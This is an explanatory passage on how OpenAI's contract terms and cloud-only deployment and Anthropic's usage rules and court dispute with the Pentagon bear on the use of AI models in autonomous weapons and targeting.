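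OpenAI says the contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from the published wording and US case law that it does not. If that is right, the Pentagon could loosen the restriction by changing its own policy. The directive that sets this policy is already overdue for an update.

OpenAI's technical limit may be firmer. The company provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices in the field. If a robot lost its radio link, it would also lose the model, which could then no longer choose its targets. But while the link worked, a model in a data centre could in principle still direct a weapon, and OpenAI relies on its own monitoring to prevent that.

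On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced more specific rules that bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, or to weaponise drones and other autonomous vehicles, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. A federal court in California ruled partly in Anthropic's favour in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's risk designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Payne's *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support ‘Clear Boundaries’*.

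One developer's refusal does not keep such models out of weapons if the customer can buy from another. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. She also notes that the European Union's AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, excludes defence entirely, so it does not keep them out either.
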